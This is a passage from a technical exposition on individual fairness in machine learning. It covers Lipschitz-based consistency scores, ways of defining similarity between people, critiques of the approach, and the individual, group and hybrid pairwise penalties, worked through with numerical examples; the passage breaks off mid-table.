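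The training penalty averages the squared residuals. A variant raises the residuals to a power higher than 2, which gives more weight to the people with the highest (worst) scores. As the power grows, the penalty approaches the square of the highest score.

The Lipschitz condition implies that the score is at most c × τ. Because the weights add up to 1, the residual equals the weighted average of the gaps ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ. The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, so the score is no larger than the weighted average of |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ|. If the Lipschitz condition holds between neighbours with constant c, each |ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ| is at most c × τ, and so is the score.

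The second step is also where the converse fails, because positive and negative gaps can cancel, as they did for the person with a prediction of 4 and neighbours at 2 and 6. Cancellation can affect a whole population too. For example, 100 people could form a line in which each person's only neighbours are the people on either side, and predictions rise by 10 from each person to the next. With equal weights, everyone except the two people at the ends has a residual of exactly 0. The end residuals are 5 in size, so the average squared residual is 0.5, while the squared gap between any two neighbours is 100. Only a residual of 0 for everyone rules out such gaps. In that case, the person with the highest prediction must have neighbours with equally high predictions, and so must those neighbours, until everyone connected to them has the same prediction.

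Suppose that, for models P and Q, each person's neighbours are everyone with the same profile, including themselves, all weighted equally. Under model P, people with the low profile have predictions of 2, 4, 4 and 4, which average 3.5, so A1 has a residual of −1.5 and the other three have 0.5. Predictions for the high profile average 5.5, and B3 has a residual of −1.5 while the other three have 0.5. Under model Q, the average is 3 for the low profile and 5 for the high profile. Everyone in group A has a residual of 1 or −1, and everyone in group B has a residual of 0.

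| Summary of the scores | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared residual | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Highest score | 1.5 | 1 |
| Share of people scoring above 0.4 | 100% | 50% |
| Share of people scoring above 0.6 | 25% | 50% |
| Share of people scoring above 1.2 | 25% | 0% |

Model Q does better on the training penalty. It also does better on the violation rate (the share of people whose score exceeds a chosen tolerance) at tolerances of 0.4 and 1.2, but model P does better at 0.6. Model P has one large inconsistency in each profile, while model Q has moderate ones for all four members of group A. Whoever chooses the summary and the tolerance can determine which model looks better, so it would be sensible to fix both before anyone sees the results.

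Counting people as their own neighbours also lowers the score more for those with few others nearby. A1's prediction under model P is 2 below that of each of the three others with the same profile, which gives a score of 1.5. If only one other person had that profile, the same gap would give a score of 1.

### Hard cases

A model that predicts 4 for all eight people satisfies both conditions under any metric and gets a perfect result on every measure in the two tables. Dwork and colleagues accept that a constant always passes, but they choose the model with the lowest loss among those that pass. The constant has a mean squared error of 1, while predicting 3 for low profiles and 5 for high ones also passes and has an error of 0. Relying on the loss to rule out a constant works less well when fairness is a penalty, because a large enough penalty weight λ pushes the predictions towards a constant.

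Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, change the measure instead. They start from a raw score s for each person and adjust it to a fairer score t. Minimising the gaps between adjusted scores would give everyone in a group the same score, and they doubt that treating people like much less qualified ones is fair at all. In their view the Lipschitz constant should be close to 1, not as small as possible. Their error for a pair is therefore

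½ × [(tᵢ − tⱼ) − (sᵢ − sⱼ)]²

averaged over pairs within each group. For raw scores of 3 and 5, leaving them alone gives an error of 0, and replacing both with 4 gives an error of 2. The measure trusts the raw scores, so any bias in their spacing carries over. It also ignores differences between groups: subtracting 10 from the score of everyone in one group leaves the error at 0.

A similar problem arises when the predictions are reversed. A model that predicts 5 for low profiles and 3 for high ones has the same gaps as the perfect model, so it passes equally well. The metric measures how alike people are but doesn't specify who should get the higher prediction. Dwork and colleagues treat this as a feature, since one metric of creditworthiness can serve both an advertiser looking for people with good credit and another looking for people with poor credit. Accuracy again distinguishes the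 models, because the reversed one has a mean squared error of 4. The measure of Zehlike and colleagues also distinguishes them, giving the reversed pair an error of 8. They separately require monotonicity, which means that a person with a higher raw score must not end up with a lower adjusted one. Their method guarantees this only within groups.

Zhao and Ng treat the score of 0 for someone with no neighbours as missing information rather than evidence of fairness, and also report violation rates for only the people who have neighbours. In one small survival dataset, a quarter of the test cases had none. Raising τ would give them neighbours, but less similar ones. The (ε, δ) condition has the same problem if an auditor checks only real people. Checking every possible person, as John, Benussi and their colleagues do, avoids it, since even an unusual applicant has hypothetical neighbours. An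 auditor can also compare each person with a copy that differs only in the sensitive attribute, which Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe as a special case of the Lipschitz approach.

A person's score can also change when the comparison group changes, even if their prediction doesn't. Under model P, A1 scores 1.5 when the comparison includes everyone with a low profile. Without group B, A2 is the only other person with a low profile, so the average falls to 3 and A1's score falls to 1. Pairwise conditions don't have this problem, because the gap between A1 and A2 is 2 in both cases. For models in use, Zhao and Ng suggest comparing each new person with a fixed reference population, with the same metric and settings each time. That makes scores comparable, but someone still has to choose the reference population. If an auditor compares people only with members of their own group, models P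 and Q both have an average squared residual of 0.5 and the same violation rate at every tolerance.

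## How similarity between people is defined

A model can meet an individual fairness condition under one similarity metric and fail it under another. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to approximate society's agreed view of how alike two people are for the task, and left the choice to regulators or civil rights organisations. But most prediction tasks have no widely accepted metric, according to *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020). Analysts have instead based similarity on recorded features, on outcomes, on a copy of the person with a different sensitive attribute, or on human judgement.

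### Distance between features

The most direct approach treats each person's features as coordinates and measures the straight-line distance between people. It doesn't require outcome data, so an organisation can apply it to new applicants. Anyone with the data can check the calculation, but someone has to choose the features and their scales.

*iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) defines people as similar if they are alike on everything relevant to the task, such as job qualifications, regardless of gender or other potentially discriminating attributes. This definition doesn't settle how to treat a feature like postcode, which may help to predict insurance claims but also reveal a customer's race. Overlapping features cause a different problem, because education counts roughly twice if the data include both years of schooling and highest degree.

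Scaling can change who is similar to whom. Suppose Ana has 5 years of experience and a test score of 70, Ben has 7 years and 71 points, and Cara has 5 years and 74 points. The table shows how far Ben and Cara are from Ana on four scales.

| Scale | Ana to Ben | Ana to Cara | Closer to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years and points | 2.24 | 4.00 | Ben |
| Months and points | 24.02 | 4.00 | Cara |
| Standard deviations (4 years, 10 points) | 0.51 | 0.40 | Cara |
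| Standard deviations (8 years, 10 points) | 0.27 | 0.40 | Ben |

The usual remedy is to standardise, which means dividing each feature by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of units, but it makes the similarity between two people depend on who else applies. If a few people near retirement apply and the standard deviation of experience rises from 4 years to 8, Ben replaces Cara as the person most similar to Ana, although nothing about the three has changed.

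After standardising, researchers still have to choose a threshold for how close two people must be to count as neighbours. Zhao and Ng count the people who have no neighbours, which can show that a threshold is too small to be useful. This count can't show whether people within the threshold deserve similar predictions.

The same number can also mean different things for different people, which a plain distance between numbers ignores. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, give the example of academic hiring. Successful researchers in programming languages tend to have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, so a recruiter who knows both fields may consider two candidates equally strong despite very different counts. Their other example is the SAT, an American university admissions test that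 applicants can pay to retake, reporting only their best score. Part of the gap between two applicants' scores may therefore reflect how many attempts each could afford.

### Closeness of outcomes

Berk and colleagues avoid the choice of features by comparing outcomes. They treat the recorded outcome as the true measure of a person's merit for the task, so people with nearly equal outcomes should get nearly equal predictions. For numerical outcomes, they give each pair of people a weight, which determines how much a gap between the two predictions adds to their fairness penalties:

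weight = exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²)

The outcomes are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 before the formula is applied. The weight is 1 for two people with the same outcome, 0.37 if their outcomes are one standard deviation apart, and 0.02 if they are two apart. In the eight-person example, each outcome is either 3 or 5 and the standard deviation is 1, so a pair with different outcomes has a weight of 0.02. For yes/no outcomes, the weight is 1 if the outcomes match and 0 if they don't.

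The rescaling greatly changes the weights. If prison sentences have a standard deviation of 20 months, two people whose sentences differ by 20 months get a weight of 0.37. Without rescaling, even a difference of 3 months would give a weight of about 0.0001. As with features, the weight also depends on everyone else in the data. If a few very long sentences raised the standard deviation to 40 months, the weight for the same two people would rise to 0.78.

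Outcomes can reflect qualities that no feature records, such as a salesperson's rapport with customers. They also allow very different careers or histories to be compared on one scale. However, they are known only for past cases. A lender can use outcome weights to train a model or audit old predictions, but not to compare two new applicants. Outcomes also depend partly on luck. Two equally careful drivers may have very different claims because one of them hit a patch of ice, and they would be weighted as dissimilar.

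Lahoti and colleagues object to similarity based on outcomes for a different reason. Fairness rules are supposed to address inequities that the training data don't capture, because the outcomes may be biased and important features may be missing. Using those same outcomes to decide who is similar would carry any bias in them into the rule.

### The same person with a different sensitive attribute

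Another approach compares each person with a copy of themselves who belongs to another group. There are two ways to make the copy, and they can give opposite results.

A bare flip changes only the sensitive attribute. The test is easy to run and understand because it requires only the model and one person's record. But any model that doesn't use the attribute passes automatically, even if other features stand in for it. Mukherjee and colleagues compared several methods for predicting whether Americans in a census dataset earned more than $50,000. One method, Project, had a perfect score for consistency when gender and race changed. Yet its true positive rates (the share of people in an income class whom the model classified correctly) still differed by 0.145 between men and women, compared with 0.179 for an ordinary model.

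A causal counterfactual changes both the protected attribute and whatever that attribute has influenced. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced this version in *Counterfactual Fairness*. This version requires the prediction for a person to have the same distribution in the actual world and in a hypothetical world where the person belongs to another group.

To calculate a causal counterfactual, the analyst needs a model of how the attribute affects the features. Suppose that, because of career breaks, being a woman reduces experience by two years. For a woman with 9 years of experience, the calculation has three steps:

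1. Work out what is particular to her. She has 9 years after losing two, so her personal component is 11.
2. Change her gender in the causal model.
3. Recalculate the features that depend on gender. As a man, she would have 11 years of experience.

A salary model that adds $1,000 per year of experience and ignores gender passes the bare flip, because changing only gender doesn't change the prediction. Under the causal counterfactual, experience also rises by two years, which raises the prediction by $2,000, so the model fails.

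The causal version of counterfactual fairness is easy to confuse with a bare flip, which changes the protected attribute and holds every other attribute constant. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines counterfactual fairness causally, but its loan example is a bare flip. The paper also describes a summary measure, the share of people whose predicted label would change.

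The main advantage of the causal version is that it can detect discrimination that works through other features. But its result is only as reliable as the causal model, and data alone are rarely enough to determine which model is right. An analyst who believed that gender had no effect on experience would find nothing wrong with the salary model above. Another might accept the two-year effect but argue that experience is a legitimate reason for higher pay whatever its cause.

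Both versions also compare each person only with copies of that person. Two equally qualified members of the same group, such as A1 and A2 in the eight-person example, can therefore get different predictions, and neither test would detect it.

### Learning a metric from judgements

People may be able to recognise similar cases even if nobody can write down the right metric. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) proposes questioning a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field. Some questions are fairly easy, such as whether applicant a is more like b or c. Others require a number, such as the distance between a and b on a scale from 0 to 1. People rarely make numerical judgements like this and may find it hard to keep them consistent, so Ilvento's method uses as few of them as possible.

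The method picks one person, r, as a reference point. The arbiter's answers to the easy questions are enough to sort everyone else by distance from r. A small number of numerical questions then attaches distances to positions in the sorted list. For any two people x and y, the estimated distance is

D_r(x, y) = |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|

If x is 0.3 from r and y is 0.5 from r, the estimate is 0.2. The true distance can't be smaller than this, because going from r to y by way of x can't be shorter than going directly. An estimate that is too low is safe for individual fairness, since it only makes the limit on the difference between the two predictions stricter, but it may reduce accuracy. If x and y are both 0.3 from r, the estimate is 0, although they could be as much as 0.6 apart. Using several reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces this problem.

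For a fixed level of precision, the number of numerical questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. Sorting 1,000 people around one reference person takes on the order of 10,000 easy comparisons. Ilvento's main results assume that the arbiter is consistent and never changes their mind, and that arbiters agree with each other. A looser version allows limited errors and lets the arbiter say that a comparison is too close to decide.

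Other methods learn how much weight each feature should have. They usually start from the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

d²(x, x′) = Σ K_ab × (x_a − x′_a) × (x_b − x′_b), summed over all pairs of features a and b

Each diagonal entry K_aa is the weight on a single feature, and the off-diagonal entries adjust for features that matter in combination. If K is the identity matrix, the measure is ordinary squared distance.

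Mukherjee and colleagues offer two ways to find K. The first, FACE, starts from groups of people whom a judge considers comparable. It finds the directions in which members of the same group differ most and removes them from the distance, on the assumption that large differences between comparable people must be irrelevant. The second, EXPLORE, uses pairs that a judge has marked as comparable or not. It chooses K to make these answers as probable as possible, assuming that the chance of a "comparable" answer is 2/(1 + exp(d²)). That is 100% at a squared distance of 0, 54% at 1 and 24% at 2. FACE is better suited to large, uniform groups, and EXPLORE to inconsistent judgements.

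Mukherjee and colleagues tested EXPLORE on the census data. With the learned metric, a fair training method reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.179 to 0.065, while balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy in each income class) fell from 82.9% to 79.4%. An earlier metric that didn't use EXPLORE had already reduced the gap to 0.068, so EXPLORE added little on this measure. They labelled two people comparable if they were in the same income class and had different genders, and not comparable if they were in different income classes. Because these labels came from recorded outcomes and not from people's judgments of each pair, the objection to using recorded outcomes also applies to this metric.

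Other researchers have collected real judgements. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) used people's assessments of defendants' risk of reoffending to test several ways of learning a metric. It used ratings of individual defendants instead of comparisons between them, because organisations are more likely to already have such ratings.

Lahoti and colleagues doubt that people can say how similar two individuals are, even approximately. They ask only who is equally deserving, and link those people in a "fairness graph". A judge can compare pairs directly or sort people into classes. When groups are too different for direct comparison, they link people from different groups who rank similarly within their own group. Their method converts everyone's features into new numbers that keep people with similar features close together and pull linked people towards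 each other. A model trained on these numbers should give linked people similar predictions. The judgements can cover a small sample of the training data, and new applicants need none. Lahoti and colleagues used human judgements about defendants and violent crime in American neighbourhoods, and concluded that the approach was practical.

### A metric from three-way comparisons

Ilvento's method still needs some numerical distances. Olson, Deng and colleagues showed in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (May 2026) how to learn a Mahalanobis distance from the easy questions alone, even if judges make mistakes.

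The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to describe noisy comparisons. Here it gives the probability that a judge finds person i more similar to k than to j:

P(k is closer) = exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))]

The probability that a judge picks one person as closer depends only on the difference between the two squared distances. Suppose the true metric gives squared differences in years of experience a weight of 1 and squared differences in test points a weight of 0.25. Ben's squared distance from Ana is then 1 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.25, and Cara's is 0.25 × 16 = 4. Cara is slightly closer, and a judge would choose her 56% of the time. If experience had a weight of 2, Ben's squared distance would be 8.25, and judges would choose Cara about 99% of the time. How often judges disagree therefore gives information about the weights.

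The algorithm works backwards from the answers to the weights:

1. For each person i, it sets up a random walk among the other people, which tends to move towards those whom judges found less similar to i. The share of time the walk spends at each person gives an estimate of that person's squared distance from i, apart from an unknown constant.
2. It removes the constants and finds a matrix K that roughly reproduces the estimated distances from people's features.
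3. It improves K by gradient descent, a series of small changes that each make the judges' actual answers more probable under the model.

The first two steps are necessary because gradient descent from an arbitrary starting point might be slow or fail to reach the true K. Olson and colleagues prove that it converges quickly if it starts close enough to the true K, and that the first two steps produce such a starting point when there are enough people. After many steps of gradient descent, the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of people. The proof assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a few combinations of features determine the true metric.

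Olson and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data and on real records about employment, credit card default, diabetes and other subjects. For each dataset, they drew a "true" metric at random, simulated answers from it, and checked whether the algorithm could recover it. They then trained a neural network to be fair under the estimated metric and measured its fairness under both metrics. For their preferred measure, they searched for a similar person for whom the network's error was larger, and divided that error by the original one. For a fair model, this ratio should average close to 1. On the five datasets in the main results, the averages under the two metrics differed by less than 1%. On data about crime in American communities, they differed by 6.2% and were also further from 1, at 1.11 under the estimated metric and 1.18 under the true one.

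The two metrics agreed much less on the largest ratio of prediction gap to distance, which is the smallest constant K that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the data. Their values differed by 1% to 160%. For credit card default, K was 2.47 under the estimated metric and 0.95 under the true one. Olson and colleagues point out that this measure is unstable, because a tiny error in a very small distance can change the ratio a lot. Still, it is the quantity that the original definition limits.

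The number of answers is a more practical concern. The experiments included each possible triplet with probability one half, which comes to about 840,000 answers for the artificial datasets of 120 people. At ten seconds per answer, a judge would need more than 2,300 hours. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover a metric from many answers of the assumed kind, but they don't show that a realistic panel could supply enough of them.

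### Spreading a few judgements over a network

Experts will usually have judged only a small share of pairs. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, try to extend such partial information to everyone else. Their method is for networks, such as customers linked by purchases or papers linked by citations, and alternates between two phases:

1. Train a model on the task, with a penalty for treating known similar pairs differently. The model produces a list of numbers describing each member of the network.
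2. Train a second model on these descriptions to predict which other pairs are similar. Add the most likely pairs to the known ones, along with some pairs chosen at random, and return to the first phase.

The random pairs are included because the second model otherwise keeps linking members who already appear in a known pair. With them, 42% to 62% of the members in the final similarity network were new.

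Salganik and colleagues tested the method on the task of sorting members of six networks into categories. They measured bias by adding up the squared differences between the descriptions of similar members, giving more weight to more similar pairs. On a network of academic co-authors, bias fell from about 32,600 for an ordinary model to 8,000 with the first phase alone and 2,800 with the full method. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell from 0.92 to 0.88 and then to 0.78. On a medical citation network, the full method reduced bias by about a third and F1 by only 0.01.

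Part of the reduction in bias may have little to do with similarity. Pulling randomly chosen pairs together tends to shrink all differences, including those between dissimilar members. A model that describes everyone in the same way also scores well on the bias measure. On one citation network, the representation method of Lahoti and colleagues had a bias of 0.00 but an F1 score of 0.37, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary model.

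The "true" similarities in these tests were also calculated from the members' features, which the model could already use. Expert judgements may depend on information missing from the features, such as the reason for a gap in someone's career, and would then be harder to extend.

### The objection from biased records

Every approach so far relies on records, or on what people make of them. This leads to a general objection to individual fairness, which has four premises:

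1. Analysts build similarity metrics from recorded features, recorded outcomes, or judgements based on them.
2. Past discrimination has affected some of these records.
3. A metric built on such records can therefore place people far apart when only discrimination separates them, and close together when discrimination has hidden a real difference.
4. Individual fairness allows different predictions for people who are far apart and demands similar ones for people who are close.

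It follows that a model can satisfy individual fairness and still reproduce past discrimination.

Suppose an employer pays a man $60,000 and an equally productive woman $50,000, and salaries have a standard deviation of $10,000. The outcome weight of Berk and colleagues is 0.37 for this pair, whereas it would be 1 if their salaries were equal. The woman and a less productive man who also earns $50,000 get a weight of 1, so the penalty is strongest for differences between their predictions. Distances based on past salary or job title would probably have a similar effect.

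The disagreement is mostly about the second premise, particularly how far the records depart from the truth. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the unobservable qualities that a decision should depend on, such as talent or grit, from the features that stand in for them. They call the space of these qualities the "construct space". One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that people who look similar on paper really are similar. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups don't differ in the qualities that matter, so any difference between them on paper comes from bias in society or in the data.

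A metric based on records works well under the first assumption, but under the second it can be very inaccurate whenever the groups' records differ. Because the construct space is unobservable, analysts can't tell from the records which assumption is right. They need other evidence, such as studies of how employers set pay, or have to make a moral choice about which differences to disregard.

One reply is to use human judgement to correct the records. Lahoti and colleagues rely on experts who know about past unfairness and can recognise when two people with different test scores are equally deserving. Ilvento similarly sees the arbiter as translating between recorded features and the qualities behind them. But judges have biases too, and Ilvento assumes that the arbiter has no explicit ones. For implicit bias, she suggests asking arbiters whether a sensitive attribute should affect a particular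 judgement. If they say no, other arbiters can judge the same case with the attribute removed or changed. This would catch some biased judgements, but not those that depend on details arbiters don't recognise as signs of race or class, such as a school's name.

Mukherjee and colleagues reply more modestly that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree, and that a metric can at least encode what they agree on, such as that names shouldn't affect the screening of job applications. The researchers applied FACE to 1,200 popular baby names and used the result to measure similarity between words. Five of seven prejudiced associations, such as that between African-American names and unpleasant words, were no longer statistically significant. This approach can reduce biases that people already recognise, but it doesn't help with contested cases, such as whether to discount a pay gap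 that results from career breaks.

A third reply is that people can at least challenge an explicit metric. Ilvento argues that disagreements between arbiters are useful because they concern specific cases, which people may find easier to resolve than disputes over abstract principles. An organisation could also keep a separate metric for each arbiter and replace one without discarding the rest. Being able to challenge or replace a metric does not make it correct, and someone still has to decide who may serve as an arbiter. Ilvento leaves this decision to philosophy and public policy, but asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of the arbiters.

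### Whether similar treatment is enough

Even a perfect metric might not make a model fair. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2021) argues that treating similar people similarly does not guarantee fairness, so individual fairness is one tool among several rather than a definition of fairness. A court that doubled every defendant's proper sentence would be consistent but unjust. Fleisher also argues that building a metric requires moral judgements, so the metric can't replace them. He adds that for many tasks the relevant values have no common scale, which would make it impossible to express the difference between two people as a single distance.

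Ilvento also notes that individual fairness doesn't require a model to treat dissimilar people differently. A tax system could charge the richest and the poorest the same rate and the middle class another, which few people would call fair. Adding a rule about dissimilar people is difficult. If three people are equally far from one another, no yes/no decision can keep them equally far apart, because at least two of them must get the same answer.

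Defenders of individual fairness can reply that nobody proposes to use it alone. Dwork and colleagues choose the most accurate model that satisfies it, which would normally rule out doubled sentences and arbitrary tax rates. But accuracy in regression means closeness to the recorded outcomes, so if past courts doubled the sentences, the most accurate model will predict doubled sentences too.

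## Pairwise penalties that run from individual to group fairness

Berk and colleagues derive three fairness penalties from the gaps in predictions between every cross pair, meaning two people with one from each group. The individual penalty increases with every gap, whatever its direction. The group penalty lets gaps in opposite directions cancel, and the hybrid penalty lets them cancel only among people with the same label.

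### The three formulas

The individual penalty squares each gap and then averages:

f1 = (1 / n₁n₂) × Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)²

The sum runs over all n₁n₂ cross pairs of a person i from group 1 and a person j from group 2, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. As before, ŷ is a prediction and y is a recorded outcome. The outcome weight d(yᵢ, yⱼ) is large when the two outcomes are close. It depends only on the data, so it doesn't change during training.

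The group penalty averages first and then squares:

f2 = [(1 / n₁n₂) × Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)]²

Each gap is the group 1 member's prediction minus the group 2 member's, so it is positive when the group 1 member's prediction is higher. f1 squares the gaps before adding them up, which removes their signs. f2 adds the gaps with their signs, so a gap of +3 in one pair offsets a gap of −3 in another pair with the same weight.

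The hybrid penalty applies to yes/no outcomes, labelled + and −:

f3 = [(1 / n₁₊n₂₊) × Σ₊ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)]² + [(1 / n₁₋n₂₋) × Σ₋ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)]²

Σ₊ sums over the cross pairs in which both people have a positive label, and n₁₊ is the number of people in group 1 with that label. The other symbols follow the same pattern. Pairs with different labels contribute nothing. The modeller can weight the two brackets differently if the treatment of people with one label matters more.

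In logistic regression, all three penalties compare the weighted sums, not the probabilities. A gap between sums of 0 and 2 therefore counts the same as a gap between 4 and 6, although the probabilities differ by 0.38 in the first case and less than 0.02 in the second. If each group has its own model, the formulas stay the same, and each person's prediction comes from their group's model.

### Values for the eight people

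Suppose the weight is 1 for people with equal outcomes and 0 otherwise, and the outcomes 3 and 5 serve as the two labels. Eight of the 16 cross pairs then count:

| Cross pairs | Gaps under model P | Gaps under model Q |
|---|---|---|
| A1 with B1 and B2 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |
| A2 with B1 and B2 | 0, 0 | +1, +1 |
| A3 with B3 and B4 | +2, 0 | −1, −1 |
| A4 with B3 and B4 | +2, 0 | +1, +1 |

For model P, the squared gaps add up to 16, so f1 is 16/16 = 1. The gaps add up to 0, so f2 is 0. The average gap is −1 for the people with an outcome of 3 and +1 for those with an outcome of 5, so f3 is 1 + 1 = 2. For model Q, the squared gaps add up to 8, so f1 is 8/16 = 0.5. The gaps add up to 0 within each outcome, so f2 and f3 are 0.

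The table also includes model R, the model from the end of the section on group fairness. It gave both groups predictions of 2, 4, 4 and 6 and passed every group test.

| Penalty | Model P | Model Q | Model R | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (individual) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| f2 (group) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f3 (hybrid) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only f1 detects a problem with model R, in which equally qualified people from different groups can get predictions of 2 and 4. Only f3 separates P from R, because under P group A does worse among people with low outcomes and better among people with high ones, while under R neither group has an advantage at either outcome.

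### Why f3 can be larger than f1

Model P has a higher f3 than f1, even though f3 allows some cancellation and f1 allows none, because the formulas divide by different numbers. Both f1 and f2 divide by all 16 cross pairs, including the eight with a weight of 0. For each label, f3 divides by only the four pairs with that label. Raw values of f1 and f3 are therefore not comparable, and the same penalty weight λ has a stronger or weaker effect depending on which penalty it multiplies.

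Averaging only over the pairs that count puts the penalties on a common scale:

| Gaps that may cancel | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gaps that involve the same person | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gaps at the same outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All gaps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row of the table allows more cancellation than the row above it, so the values never rise. The row for gaps that involve the same person averages each person's gaps, squares the result and then averages over all eight people. This row is not one of the three penalties. Zhao and Ng's penalty cancels gaps in the same way, but it also compares people within the same group and needs no group labels.

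The denominators matter most when one label is rare. Suppose 10% of each group defaults on a loan. Then 1% of cross pairs consist of two defaulters, and 81% consist of two people who repaid. As a result, f1 gives a gap between the groups' defaulters 1/81 the weight of an equal gap between those who repaid, while f3 weights the two gaps equally. A bank would therefore learn little from f1 about whether its model treats defaulters in both groups alike.

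### Averages and spread

The formulas become easier to interpret if every cross pair has a weight of 1. Let m₁ and m₂ be the groups' average predictions. The average of ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ over all cross pairs is then m₁ − m₂, so

f2 = (m₁ − m₂)²

This is the square of the mean gap. Berk and colleagues note that a constant weight recovers the older requirement of equal means. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, a 2026 paper on networks that satisfy fairness limits by design, still uses a version of this penalty in one of its comparison methods, which sums the squared differences between groups' average scores.

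For f1, split each gap into three parts:

ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ = (m₁ − m₂) + (ŷᵢ − m₁) − (ŷⱼ − m₂)

The last two parts are each person's distance from their own group's average. Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products. Every cross product averages to 0, because distances from an average always do. What remains is

f1 = (m₁ − m₂)² + v₁ + v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the predictions within each group. So f1 contains all of f2 and adds a charge for spread. Under model P, both groups average 4.5 and the variances are 2.75 and 0.75, so f1 is 3.5. The perfect model also gets a penalty, of 2, because people with different outcomes rightly get different predictions. This is why the outcome weight is needed.

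With a weight of 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, the same algebra applies within each label t. Let gₜ be the difference between the groups' average predictions among people with label t, let v₁ₜ and v₂ₜ be the variances there, and let qₜ be the share of all cross pairs in which both people have that label. Then:

- f1 = Σ qₜ × (gₜ² + v₁ₜ + v₂ₜ)
- f2 = (Σ qₜ × gₜ)²
- f3 = Σ gₜ²

In the example, qₜ is ¼ for both outcomes. Model P has average gaps of −1 and +1, and its two variances add up to 1 at each outcome, so half of its f1 comes from average gaps and half from spread. Model Q has no average gaps, so its f1 comes entirely from spread in group A.

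The hybrid penalty therefore measures whether the groups have the same average prediction at each outcome. This is a weaker form of outcome-conditional parity, which compares whole distributions. The hybrid is better understood as a more detailed group measure, although Germino and colleagues describe it as measuring group and individual fairness at once. f3 has no variance term, which is why it is 0 for model R.

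Conversely, f1 does protect people within a group, even though it never compares them directly. If the predictions for A1 and A2 are both close to B1's, they must be close to each other. This protection fails at outcomes that occur in only one group. If everyone with an outcome of 7 belonged to group A, no cross pair would have that outcome, and these people's predictions could differ by any amount without raising f1.

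The formulas also make f1 and f3 quick to calculate for yes/no outcomes, because they need only averages and variances. The smoother weight for numerical outcomes has no such shortcut. In their experiments, Berk and colleagues used a random sample of cross pairs, twice as many as there were people in the smaller group. For their data on prison sentences, this was 770 of more than two million pairs. They report that larger samples did not substantially improve the results, and that for yes/no outcomes, using many more pairs made their software unstable under the individual penalty.

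### Why f2 never exceeds f1

The outcome weights that Berk and colleagues use are never above 1, and in that case f2 cannot be larger than f1, whatever the model. Write g for the gap in a cross pair, d for its weight and N for the number of cross pairs. Each product d × g equals √d × (√d × g), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(Σ d × g)² ≤ (Σ d) × (Σ d × g²)

Dividing both sides by N² turns the left side into f2 and the right side into the average weight times f1. Since the average weight is at most 1,

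f2 ≤ (average weight) × f1 ≤ f1

In the eight-person example, the average weight is 0.5, so f2 can be at most half of f1. For numerical outcomes that follow the same normal distribution in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1, the average weight is about 0.45. The two penalties are equal only in special cases, such as when every pair has a weight of 1 and the same gap. Without the limit on the weights, f2 could exceed f1. For example, if every pair had a weight of 4 and a gap of 1, f1 would be 4 and f2 would be 16.

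A model with a small f1 therefore has a small f2, but the reverse need not hold. In *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty*, Do, Putzel and colleagues (2022) use a related inequality to justify a penalty close to f1. They want groups to have the same average prediction at each outcome, including in models such as logistic regression that transform a weighted sum into a prediction. They prove that the squared difference between two groups' average predictions is at most the average squared gap between the weighted sums, multiplied by a factor that depends on the slope of the transformation. For logistic regression, this factor is at most 1/16, the square of the steepest slope.

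Equal average sums do not guarantee equal average probabilities. Suppose everyone in one group has a sum of 2, while half of the other group has a sum of 0 and the other half a sum of 4. The average sums match, and f2 is 0 with equal weights. But the average probability is 0.88 in the first group and 0.74 in the second, because the conversion from sums to probabilities flattens out at high sums. The average squared gap between the sums is 4, and this nonzero value indicates that the probabilities may differ.

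### Ranges in place of labels

The formula for f3 requires people with exactly the same label, but numerical outcomes rarely repeat. Berk and colleagues used only f1 and f2 on their numerical datasets. They mention that a modeller could group the cross pairs in other ways, or apply a penalty to only some of them, which they call bucketing. The natural equivalent of a label is a range of outcomes, such as sentences of 24 to 36 months. The hybrid penalty would square the average gap in each range, then add up or average the results.

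The width of the ranges determines how much can cancel. Suppose the outcomes in the example differed slightly: 2.9 for A1 and B1, 3.1 for A2 and B2, 4.9 for A3 and B3, and 5.1 for A4 and B4. The table shows the average squared gap per range, with every pair in a range weighted equally.

| Ranges | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| One range for all outcomes | 0 | 0 |
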